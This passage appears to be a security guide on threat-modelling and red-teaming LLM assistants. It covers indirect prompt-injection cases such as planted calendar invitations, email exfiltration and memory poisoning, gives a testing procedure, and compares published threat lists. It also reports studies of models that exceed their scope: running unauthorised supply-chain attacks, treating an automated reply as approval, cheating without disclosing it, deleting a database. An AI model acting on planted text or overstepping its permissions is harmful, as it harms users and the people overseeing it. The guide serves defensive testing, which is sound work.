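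In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a way to exploit Gemini through calendar invitations. As The Hacker News describes it, the attacker sends an invitation whose description contains instructions in ordinary language. The instructions take effect when the user asks Gemini an everyday question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the invitation along with the user's other events, summarises the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and writes the summary into a new calendar event. The user sees a harmless answer, but Miggo said that in many company calendars the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

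Miggo described the attack as needing no direct user interaction, although the user does have to ask Gemini something. Asking about the day's meetings is an ordinary use of the assistant, so advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped.

Each step used a permitted function. Outsiders can send invitations, Gemini can read its user's calendar and create events, and colleagues can see events that the calendar's settings share with them. Nobody guessed a password or sent a malformed request. Calendar's privacy controls should have blocked a direct attempt to open the private meetings, but Gemini acted as a confused deputy, using its permitted access on the attacker's behalf.

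In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo calls the planted text "syntactically innocuous", meaning that a user could plausibly have made the same request. People ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and save the result. The request becomes harmful when an outsider writes it and Gemini acts on it with the user's permissions.

Gemini lacked a barrier between text from outsiders and actions taken with the user's rights. Google could have required the user's approval before Gemini created an event, hidden such events from everyone else by default, or prevented Gemini from writing to the calendar in reply to a simple question. Each option would make the assistant somewhat less convenient for honest users. Google confirmed the vulnerability and addressed it, but neither article explains what Google changed.

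Both articles describe a demonstration by researchers and report neither victims nor a success rate, so the attack's scale and reliability are unknown. The method was not entirely new. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) had already drawn attention to a paper that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Blocking one of these routes therefore gives limited assurance about the others.

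To find this fault, a tester has to attack the whole assistant by indirect prompt injection. Two test accounts are enough, one for the victim and one for an outsider. The tester puts a made-up name into a private meeting on the victim's calendar, uses the outsider's account to send the victim an invitation containing planted text, and asks Gemini an ordinary question as the victim. Then the tester searches everything the outsider can see for the made-up name. The tester has to look beyond Gemini's reply because in Miggo's attack the reply was harmless and the leak was in the calendar.

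The search has to cover every place where the assistant can write. The Hacker News quotes the security firm Praetorian on a related attack, in which an assistant revealed its system prompt through a form field. Praetorian says data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to, however well the chat window is protected. For the retailer's assistant, these places include outgoing email and the contact address on each account.

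Unlike the Instagram case, this incident had no existing check that somebody could simply repair. A design review could reasonably find that the calendar's sharing settings were too open or that Gemini had more power than it needed, and a strict reviewer might call either one a conventional fault. But sharing events with colleagues and having an assistant create them are both normal uses of these products.

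### Three kinds of fault

A tester can sort incidents like these by asking what would happen without the model.

- A conventional fault with an AI-specific consequence, as in Lilli. The attack works without any conversation. The model matters because the attacker can read what people told it or change its instructions.
- An authorisation fault reached through conversation, as in the Instagram case. The attacker makes the request in ordinary language, but ordinary software should have refused it whoever or whatever passed it on. Repairing that check stops the attack even if the model stays just as easy to persuade.
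- Misuse with no conventional fault, as in the Gemini case. Without the model there is no attack, because the invitation is just text in a calendar. Every component applies its own rules correctly, and the harm comes from the model acting on the wrong person's words.

The boundary between the last two depends on which rules the firm has set. If the retailer requires customers to prove their identity before changing a contact email and the harness fails to enforce this, that is an authorisation fault. If the retailer has left the decision to the model, no check has failed, though the tester can still report the missing check as a design weakness.

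A tester may still have something to report when a vendor says its product worked as intended, because the intended behaviour of one part can allow harm through another. Meta said this about a tool that helped people steal accounts. The Hacker News reports that Google said the same of services in its Vertex AI cloud platform, after the security firm XM Cyber showed how an attacker with minimal permissions could take over a more powerful service identity.

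Authorisation faults may become more common as firms build more of their software with AI. The same article summarises an analysis of five AI coding tools, which were good at avoiding SQL injection but struggled with business logic and API authorisation.

Some incidents combine these kinds, as when an injected instruction exploits a flaw in a coding agent's harness. The scheme also leaves out models that exceed their instructions with no attacker involved, but it is still useful for choosing tests. The retailer could have all three faults at once: an SQL injection in the orders API, a contact-email tool that never checks who is asking, and help articles through which a supplier can give the assistant instructions. A conventional team might find the SQL injection and, if it used the chat, the contact-email fault. An AI red team might find the contact-email fault and the poisoned article, but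 would have little reason to try odd field names in the orders API. The retailer needs both kinds of test, and someone responsible for the tools that fall between them.

| | Lilli | Instagram recovery | Gemini and Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access used | Endpoints that required no login, then the database behind them | The assistant's power to start a password reset for any account | The user's own rights to read the calendar and create events |
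| Missing control | A login on 22 endpoints, a fixed list of field names, and protection for stored prompts | A check that the email address belonged to the account | A barrier between outsiders' text and actions taken with the user's rights |
| Scale | 46.5 million messages within reach, by the attacker's count; no evidence of access to client data, by the owner's | At most 20,225 accounts taken over | A demonstration, with no reported victims |
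| Part played by the model | None in the break-in; its prompts were open to change | Passed on a request that other software should have refused | Acted on instructions in an outsider's invitation |
| Kind of fault | Conventional, with an AI-specific consequence | Ordinary authorisation fault, reached through conversation | No conventional fault |
| Test that could have found it | Manual API test or source-code review | Business-logic test through the chat | Indirect prompt injection against the whole assistant |

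## Drawing the threat model: who can write to the model and what it can do

In all three incidents, a diagram of the system could have shown the dangerous route before anyone used it: from an open endpoint to Lilli's stored prompts, from a public chat to Instagram's password resets, and from a stranger's invitation to a shared calendar. A route on a diagram does not prove a fault exists, but it gives testers a specific place to look.

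A threat model records these routes. It describes in writing what a firm must protect, who might attack it, what attackers can reach and what would count as harm. To write one for the support assistant, the analyst needs the data-flow diagram, the list of tools and someone who knows the retailer's rules on refunds and accounts.

### What changes when the diagram includes a model

Conventional threat modelling also starts from a data-flow diagram. The analyst marks the trust boundaries on it, the places where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one and so need to be checked. For the retailer's website, the main boundary runs between the customer's browser and the web server. The code behind that boundary belongs to the retailer, so the orders system can reasonably accept its requests.

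The threat model has to treat the language model as a component that outsiders can steer, because strangers write part of the text it processes and that text affects its output. This is true even though the same diagram would also place the model behind the boundary, since the retailer set it up and connected it. David C tells designers to assume that a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools. That assumption puts a second trust boundary between the model's output and every action, and a tool call that crosses it deserves as much suspicion as a request from the open internet.

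Attackers can also reach the model through stored text. On an ordinary website, the main danger in a help article is a hidden script, which the software can remove. Once an assistant reads the article, a plain English sentence in it may affect what happens to a customer's account. Order records carry the same risk if they include delivery notes that customers typed at checkout.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping the established frameworks but treating an agent as both software and an actor within the company. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, so the payment system may not block the renewal. But renewing commits the company to a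 contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. A diagram of connections and credentials would not show this problem, so the analyst also has to write down what the agent is meant to do.

### The procedure

The work has five steps, and each uses the results of the ones before it.

1. List the outcomes that must not happen.
2. List every source of text that reaches the context, and who can write to it.
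3. List every tool, with the data it handles, the authority it uses and whether anyone can undo its effects.
4. Mark each place where untrusted text can lead to a tool call.
5. Record whose authority the software checks at that place.

The retailer's list of outcomes is short:

- someone other than the owner takes control of a customer's account
- someone sees another customer's name, address or purchases
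- the retailer pays a refund that its policy forbids
- the retailer cannot work out afterwards what the assistant did

This list does not mention prompt injection because it has to cover each harm however the attacker causes it. A customer who loses her account suffers the same harm whether the attacker used a planted instruction, a false story or an SQL injection.

For the second step, the support assistant has four main sources of text. Logged-in customers write in the chat window, anyone can send an email, the retailer's staff and suppliers edit the help articles, and a few employees maintain the system prompt. The analyst should record who can write to each source, which may be more people than the retailer intends. A full inventory would also include delivery notes in order records, email attachments, summaries of earlier conversations and the descriptions of the tools. One way to find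 every source is to have a developer print the complete context for a real request and then identify who wrote each line.

The third step produces this table.

| Action | Data and authority | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Reads any customer's name, address and purchases | Not once an outsider has seen them |
| Refund up to $200 | Pays out the retailer's money | Only if it catches the payment in time |
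| Change a contact email | Redirects the messages for any customer's account | It can restore the address, but not what a stranger took in the meantime |
| Search the help articles | Brings articles, including suppliers' text, into the context | There is nothing to undo |
| Send a reply | Sends out anything that the context holds | No |

Replying, in the last row, is the action most useful to a thief of personal data. It is easy to overlook because the retailer does not count it as a tool.

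OpenAI's term "maximum completed effect" helps with the column on undoing. It means the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The refund tool's $200 limit applies to each call, so if nothing counts the calls, the maximum is $200 times the number of refunds the assistant can issue before someone at the retailer notices.

### Four sources against four tools

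In the fourth step, the analyst makes a table of text sources against tools and writes in each cell the worst thing that text from that source could cause through that tool.

| Source and writers | Look up an order | Refund up to $200 | Change a contact email | Search the help articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: logged-in customers | A customer gives another person's order number and learns her address | A customer claims that undamaged goods arrived broken | A customer takes over another customer's account | The search brings a supplier's text into the context |
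| Email: anyone | A stranger learns a customer's address from the reply | A stranger obtains a refund on a false claim | A stranger takes over a customer's account | The search brings a supplier's text into the context |
| Help articles: staff and suppliers | Planted text makes the assistant fetch orders that nobody asked about | Planted text overrides the refund policy | Planted text redirects the account of the customer in the chat | One article leads the assistant to another |
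| System prompt: a few employees | A bad edit lets anyone see any order | A bad edit approves every claim | A bad edit removes the identity questions | A bad edit sends customers to the wrong article |

Sixteen cells are too many to test with equal care, but they overlap considerably. The four in the search column involve no direct harm if the retailer runs the search itself and no outside company sees the queries. They matter because searches bring suppliers' text into the conversation, and the help-article row already covers what that text can do.

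The other three cells in the system-prompt row depend on who can edit the prompt and whether anyone reviews the changes. A conventional tester can find this out by examining the permissions on the file or database that holds the prompt.

That leaves nine cells, which form four priority paths.

| Path | What goes wrong | Whose authority should count |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or email to a change of contact email | An outsider takes over someone else's account | The account's owner |
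| Help article to a change of contact email | A supplier takes over the account of a customer who is chatting | The account's owner, for this particular change |
| Chat, email or help article to an order lookup, then a reply | Personal details reach the wrong person | The person who will receive the reply |
| Chat, email or help article to a refund | The retailer pays a claim that its policy forbids | Whoever decides on refunds at the retailer |

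The order reflects who can start each path and how bad the result is. Anyone with an email account can attempt the first, and a customer may never fully recover what they lose. Fewer people can edit a help article, but the damage is the same. Refunds come last because each one is small, although a retailer with thin margins might reasonably put them higher.

In the fifth step, the analyst identifies whose authority the software checks on each path. The orders and account systems check only the service account. Nobody yet knows whether the harness checks anything more, so the analyst writes "unknown" in the threat model for the tester to resolve.

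The two contact-email paths need to be considered separately. Suppose the harness ensures that each request concerns the logged-in customer's account. That stops a customer from naming another customer's account, and it stops a stranger who can only send email. It does not stop the planted article, because the logged-in customer owns the account being changed. The request passes the check even though she only asked how to clean a lamp and the assistant changed her contact email to an address that a supplier chose.

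David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the support assistant could search the help articles while handling a stranger's email, but could not access an account. Applied strictly, the rule would also block legitimate work. Suppliers have no right to issue refunds, so after reading a supplier's article the assistant could not refund anybody for the rest of the conversation. It is still useful to ask of every path whether the person who wrote the text could have carried out the action without the assistant.

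### Leaks through outgoing email

The path from an order lookup to a reply needs a closer look, because the assistant can leak data by email in several ways.

In the simplest case, a stranger sends an order number and receives the customer's address in the reply. The tester should find out how the harness chooses recipients. If it uses the reply address in the incoming message, or copies everyone on the thread, the sender decides where the data goes.

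An attacker can also steal data less directly, by relying on a user to make an innocent request. Slides on agentic security (2026) by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list of risks for AI agents, describe a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company. The retailer's assistant might do something similar when a customer forwards a message someone else wrote.

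Data can also leave inside a message that goes to the right person. Willison notes that an assistant can pass information to an outsider by loading an image from the outsider's website or offering the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data. The tester therefore has to inspect the links and images in outgoing email as well as the text.

Finally, a changed contact email leaks information over time. Even if the assistant discloses nothing itself, the retailer's other systems will keep sending messages to the new address until somebody corrects it.

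Ordinary software faults belong on the same diagram, since an attacker can combine them with the model. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections in the product made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Separate teams assessing the software and the model might each have rated their own findings as minor.

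### The people behind the text

Several kinds of people could use the priority paths, and the tester has to imitate them differently.

Users write to the assistant directly. Some are real customers who want refunds for goods they intend to keep, and others are strangers using a customer's name. Users see the assistant's reply and can adjust their story before trying again. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an approach.

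Someone who writes content that the assistant reads may never speak to the assistant. A supplier who plants text in a help article does not know which customer's question will lead the assistant to retrieve it, or when, and learns that the attack worked only if the assistant sends something out or changes something the supplier can see. A tester imitating this supplier needs permission to edit an article and a second account to play the customer.

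An insider uses valid credentials to edit the system prompt or the articles. One altered sentence in the prompt affects every conversation, and an employee who rewrites the refund policy in a hurry can cost the retailer as much as a fraudster can. The Lilli case shows that an outsider may gain the same power by breaking into the database that holds the prompts.

A tool's supplier can influence the model but would not appear on a list of users. If the retailer rented its article search from another company, that company would write both the tool's description and its results, and the model would process both. The supplier may be honest and the tool can still be used in an attack. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker feeds crafted data to a tool for managing code repositories, the tool returns text that suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials.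 Ordinary updates can also cause trouble. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data may later gain the ability to change it.

### A model that exceeds its instructions

The support assistant could also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. Suppose an honest customer's $350 chair arrives broken. The refund tool allows at most $200 per refund, so the assistant issues two refunds of $175 each. Both are within the limit, but the retailer wanted an employee to decide on any larger amount. Sotiropoulos cites a more serious case in which a software-writing agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database.

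The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In September 2026, it published a study of how often OpenAI's models, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

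These rates do not predict what a retailer's assistant would do. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it was testing agents on hacking tasks, with far more freedom than an assistant with four tools has. It also named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning the model may have behaved differently because it found signs that its surroundings were not real.

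OpenAI's own tests favour the newer model. It tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released products, exceeded the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra less prone to unauthorised transactions and excessive access, and more robust to prompt injection. The two organisations ranked the same two models in opposite orders, but both results can be correct because the tasks differed. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A retailer should not treat a good score on someone else's test as evidence about its own assistant. The figures also go out of date quickly. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2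 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but that test measured hacking skill and not whether the model stays within its scope.

AISI has seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026, it gave seven models live internet access and tested them in 122 runs of two of its cyber challenges. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to the passage of its technical report that Willison quotes. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Unclear instructions may have contributed. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with their internet access.

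In the September simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the retailer's harness sends a similar default reply when no employee is available, the analyst should record that the approval step does not protect anything.

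The retailer also needs an independent record of the assistant's tool calls, because it cannot rely on the assistant's own account of what it did. In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach a goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the models did not reliably disclose this when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

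The source-by-tool table does not show tool misuse that nobody prompted, because every row starts with someone's text. To cover it, the analyst goes through the columns again and asks, for each tool, what would happen if the model called it at the wrong time or too often.

### Two quick tests of dangerous combinations

A firm with dozens of assistants cannot draw a full table for each one right away. Two simple tests from 2025 help it decide where to begin.

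Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support assistant has all three, because it reads order records, receives email from anyone and sends replies. Checking for these features takes a minute and correctly identifies the path data could take from an order lookup to a reply. Removing any one of them breaks that path. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the external communication, so that planted instructions could no longer send the data out.

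The trifecta covers only data theft. If the retailer ran a smaller assistant that could read email and pay refunds but not see order or customer records, it would pass the test because it has no private data to steal. A stranger could still email it a convincing false story and collect a $200 refund.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. It describes three properties:

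- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as an account or a payment. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session (one continuous context). An agent that needs all three should not act on its own, and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

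The support assistant again has all three, so the retailer has to remove one or add supervision. It cannot remove A, because the assistant has to read what strangers write. Without B, the assistant could answer questions from the help articles but could not discuss an order. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the assistant prepare refunds, account changes and sensitive replies for someone else to approve.

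The choice of approver matters. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that asks its user to confirm each booking. This works when a planted instruction would harm the user. On the retailer's support desk, the person in the conversation may be the attacker, who will confirm the change of contact email, so the approval has to come from an employee or the real owner of the account.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, where each overlap between two properties is labeled "Safe". That label is too generous because each pair has its own exceptions.

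When a system appears to have A and C but not B, the result depends on what the analyst counts as sensitive. The smaller refund assistant holds no private data, so a hurried analyst might call it safe, but one who counts the payment system as sensitive would call it unsafe.

A system with B and C but not A handles no untrusted text, but its model may still exceed its instructions, as with the two $175 refunds.

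An assistant with A and B but not C can only advise, so any harm depends on someone acting on its advice. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant tells a finance worker that it has verified the policy requirements, so a payment to a supplier is safe. A false entry in the assistant's memory influenced that conclusion, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

Meta qualifies the rule more carefully in its article than in its diagram. It says that the rule does not deal with an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in a reply, and that a design that follows the rule can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Both tests are useful for finding systems that need attention first, but they cannot show that a system is safe or identify the missing check. Meta's Instagram assistant had all three properties, but a tester would have had to follow the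 path to the recovery system to discover that this system did not compare the email addresses.

### Where threat models go wrong

A common mistake is to draw the whole assistant as one trusted box between customers and databases. This hides the model, the harness, the service account, the stored text, and the boundary between the model's output and its actions. Every request that leaves the box appears to come from the retailer. OpenAI suggests first modelling the parts separately: the credentials, the software that runs the agent, the points that enforce policy, and the tools. This makes the work manageable but is not enough by itself. In the Gemini case, every part followed its own rules, and the fault appeared only along the route from the invitation to the shared calendar. OpenAI also recommends tracing each path from untrusted text to an action and testing combinations of tools, such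 as access to sensitive data together with the ability to send messages outside.

Analysts also leave out memory, the text an assistant keeps from one conversation and reads in another. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. If the retailer let its assistant save notes about customers, a false note from an email on Monday could support a refund in a chat on Friday. A test that begins every trial with an empty memory would miss this attack. A careless use of the Rule of Two would also miss it, because Friday's chat counts as a new session even though the untrusted text is still in memory. The notes need their own row in the source-by-tool table.

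Logs are missing from many diagrams too, perhaps because they seem separate from the system they record. A thief may want them because they hold copies of customers' messages, and an attacker may want to alter them because they are the only reliable evidence of what the assistant did. If another model reads the logs to write a weekly summary, they become another source of untrusted text. How much to keep is a matter of judgement. David C suggests that firms may need to log the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, whereas OpenAI advises them to minimise or redact sensitive content because it creates privacy obligations. For the retailer, a reasonable minimum would be to record who started each conversation, each tool call with its result, and which rule or person allowed the call.

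Other threat models list attacks without their consequences. Published catalogues such as STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists can remind a team of attacks it forgot, but they cannot define what counts as harm for the retailer. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted text telling it to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may try to comply, but if the repository's rules block the change, it never reaches the live product. A team whose list says only "prompt injection" would rate this agent the same as one whose repository had no such rules.

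Each entry in the support assistant's threat model should state who can write to the model, what path their text takes, what is checked along the way and what could result. For example, anyone who can send an email may be able to change a customer's contact address, because the account system checks only the service account, and the customer then loses her account to a stranger. An entry that reads only "prompt injection by email, high risk" gives the tester very little to work with. Each entry should also include the person at the retailer who is responsible for that path and the changes that would require a new review, such as a new tool, a new source of text or a higher refund limit.

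## Published threat lists and what each is good for

Several organisations publish aids that help a team find what its own threat model may have missed. These aids do different jobs, although people often call them all frameworks. STRIDE and MAESTRO are methods for finding threats. MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI 100-2 are catalogues that name and sort known attacks. OWASP publishes two ranked lists of risks and a guide with test cases.

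One entry from the retailer's threat model shows how the lists differ. In it, a stranger uses an email to persuade the assistant to change a customer's contact address.

### STRIDE and MAESTRO

Microsoft introduced STRIDE in 1999, and it is still one of the best-known threat-modelling methods. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst goes through a data-flow diagram of the system and asks whether each of the six could happen at each component and connection.

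The email attack involves all six threats. The stranger spoofs a customer and gains a privilege that belongs to the service account. Altering the record is tampering, misdirecting the reset links discloses information, and the customer's loss of her account is denial of service. If the logs name only the service account, nobody can prove who asked for the change, which is the repudiation threat. Two analysts might file the same threat under different letters, but this does no harm because the letters are only prompts to examine each point.

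STRIDE depends heavily on the diagram, so it misses threats inside anything drawn as a single trusted box. Its six categories also assume an attacker, so harm without one, such as the two $175 refunds, doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, adapts the method to AI. It starts from the assets of a machine-learning project, such as the training data and the trained model, and is used to work out how each could fail. That suits a company that trains its own models, but a retailer that rents one controls few of those assets. The retailer can manage with ordinary STRIDE if it draws the model as a separate component and checks, for every tool, whether the model could use it for the wrong person or without being asked.

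MAESTRO is a newer method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for systems built from AI agents. The analyst divides the system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure and the surrounding users and agents. The analyst then lists the threats in each layer, followed by those that cross between layers. The email attack crosses layers, since a stranger's story misleads the model and the harness passes the result to the account system. Looking across layers would help to find faults like the one in Gemini. But analysing seven layers creates a lot of paperwork for one model with four tools, and the method makes more sense when several agents pass work to each other.

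Neither method produces a test. According to a published summary, the Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers testing an agent's whole chain of actions and leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO.

### MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS groups techniques, or methods of attack, under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting in or taking data out. ATLAS also contains case studies of attacks and research demonstrations.

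A tester would probably file the stranger's email under prompt injection and misuse of an agent's tools, though it fits only loosely because it contains no hidden command. ATLAS is most useful once a team knows its paths and wants ideas for attacking them, or wants to describe a finding in terms other security teams will recognise. It cannot supply the retailer's rule about who may change a contact email.

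NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. It separates systems that predict or classify from those that generate content, then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The email attack happens after deployment and violates the system's integrity, meaning the attacker makes it act against its intended purpose.

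The taxonomy also distinguishes direct attacks from indirect ones, and the stranger's email could count as either. The assistant answers him, which makes him a user in one sense, but his message also sits in an inbox that the assistant processes for the retailer. A client and a tester should settle such questions in the contract, and AI 100-2 gives them careful definitions to start from. They can't run a test from it alone, because it was not written as a test manual.

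### OWASP's two ranked lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is probably the aid that clients ask for most. Articles about a 2026 edition are correct: OWASP (2026) has it on its own website, dated 3 August 2026. In order, the ten risks are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, or running up the victim's computing bill
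7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search systems that feed documents to a model
10. Improper output handling

The ranking is mostly expert opinion. A vote by practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. No earlier edition used such data.

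Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because such databases mainly hold reported flaws in products. A false story that fools one retailer's assistant may never get an entry. Invicti goes too far when it concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

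Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, which moved it from ninth to seventh. The two sources agreed well on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

Excessive agency is also the entry that best fits the email attack. Its three causes are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and each raises a question for the retailer. Does the assistant need a tool for changing contact emails? Does that tool need rights over every customer's account? Should the assistant act without anyone's approval? These questions are useful in a design review, but answering them does not test the assistant.

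A team should not use the ranks to decide what to skip. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, so a retailer that tested only the top five would miss it, even though its scope grew. It now covers software that automatically loads outside images and other resources mentioned in a model's reply, which is one way the support assistant could leak an address by email.

The 2026 edition also draws a line between two roles for a model. Invicti reports that the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, and that a separate list covers it as an actor with tools and memory. This is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. It is organised around what agents do:

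| Code | Risk | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A planted instruction replaces the customer's request |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | A permitted tool does something harmful |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger benefits from the service account's rights |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain | A rented search tool returns hostile text |
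| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Not relevant unless the assistant can run code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false note from Monday supports a refund on Friday |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Not relevant to a single agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | Other systems act on a wrong change of address |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust in agents | An employee approves a refund on the assistant's word |
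| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The assistant exceeds its instructions |

The email attack most clearly fits ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI03 (privilege abuse). In his slides, Sotiropoulos counts harmful sequences of calls as tool misuse even when every call stays within policy and permissions, and he gives a confused deputy as his example of privilege abuse. ASI01 fits less well because he describes attackers hiding new goals in documents and emails, and the stranger hides nothing.

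The agentic list would also help the retailer's analyst check a first diagram for gaps. It takes a few minutes to read, and it covers memory (ASI06) and gullible approvers (ASI09), which first diagrams often leave out.

Testers should give the edition and name with every code they cite from either list, because names and numbering vary. Sotiropoulos's slides call ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack". The numbering of the LLM list is a bigger problem. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A page from Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, still uses the 2025 meaning when it matches ASI02 and ASI03 to LLM06. An entry that reads only "LLM06: no findings" could therefore refer to either account takeover or computing costs.

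### The AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) published the first version of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025. The guide covers prompt injection, which the *Web Security Testing Guide* leaves out, and much else. Its repository has files for 32 tests in four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Some summaries give a total of 44, including mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions that lets AI agents apply the guide. However, the test numbers in that summary also add up to 32.

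The OWASP guide covers trustworthiness, which is broader than security. Its application tests include bias, toxic output and whether the system can explain its answers. A client who orders "the OWASP AI tests" without specifying which ones could pay for a study of bias when they were worried about account takeover.

Two of the tests apply to the stranger's email. AITG-APP-02 covers indirect prompt injection, and AITG-APP-06 covers the limits of an agent's behaviour. In mastepanoski's restatement, a tester using AITG-APP-06 tries the permission boundary of each capability, attempts unauthorised tool calls, checks whether high-impact actions need a person's approval, and tries to combine minor actions into a serious one. Signs of failure include an action outside the agent's defined scope and a missing approval step.

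This is much closer to a test than a heading such as "excessive agency", but the retailer still has to fill in the details. In a finished version, the tester might create a customer account, then email the support address from a mailbox never linked to that account and ask to change the contact email, giving a plausible reason. The system fails if the account's record changes, whatever the assistant writes in its reply. The published test could not specify the unlinked mailbox, because that detail comes from the retailer's own rule about who may change an account.

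| Aid | What it offers for the email attack | What the retailer must add | A test to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six questions to ask at each point on the diagram | A diagram that shows the model separately | No |
| MAESTRO | A search for threats within and across layers | The layers of its own system | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Names for the techniques, and past cases | The path, the rule and the harm | No, but ideas for one |
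| NIST AI 100-2 | Definitions of the attack and the attacker's goal | A decision on whether the email is direct or indirect | No |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Excessive agency and its three causes | Which tools and rights are excessive | No |
| OWASP agentic list | Tool misuse and privilege abuse | Whose authority should count | No |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | An objective, an approach and signs of failure | Accounts, the exact rule and the number of trials | Nearly |

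### Whether the aids agree

There seems to be no published study comparing how much these aids cover or how consistently people apply them. Researchers could run one by giving several teams the same AI system with known faults and counting the faults each team finds with its assigned aid. Each aid would need more than one team, to show whether teams using the same aid get the same result.

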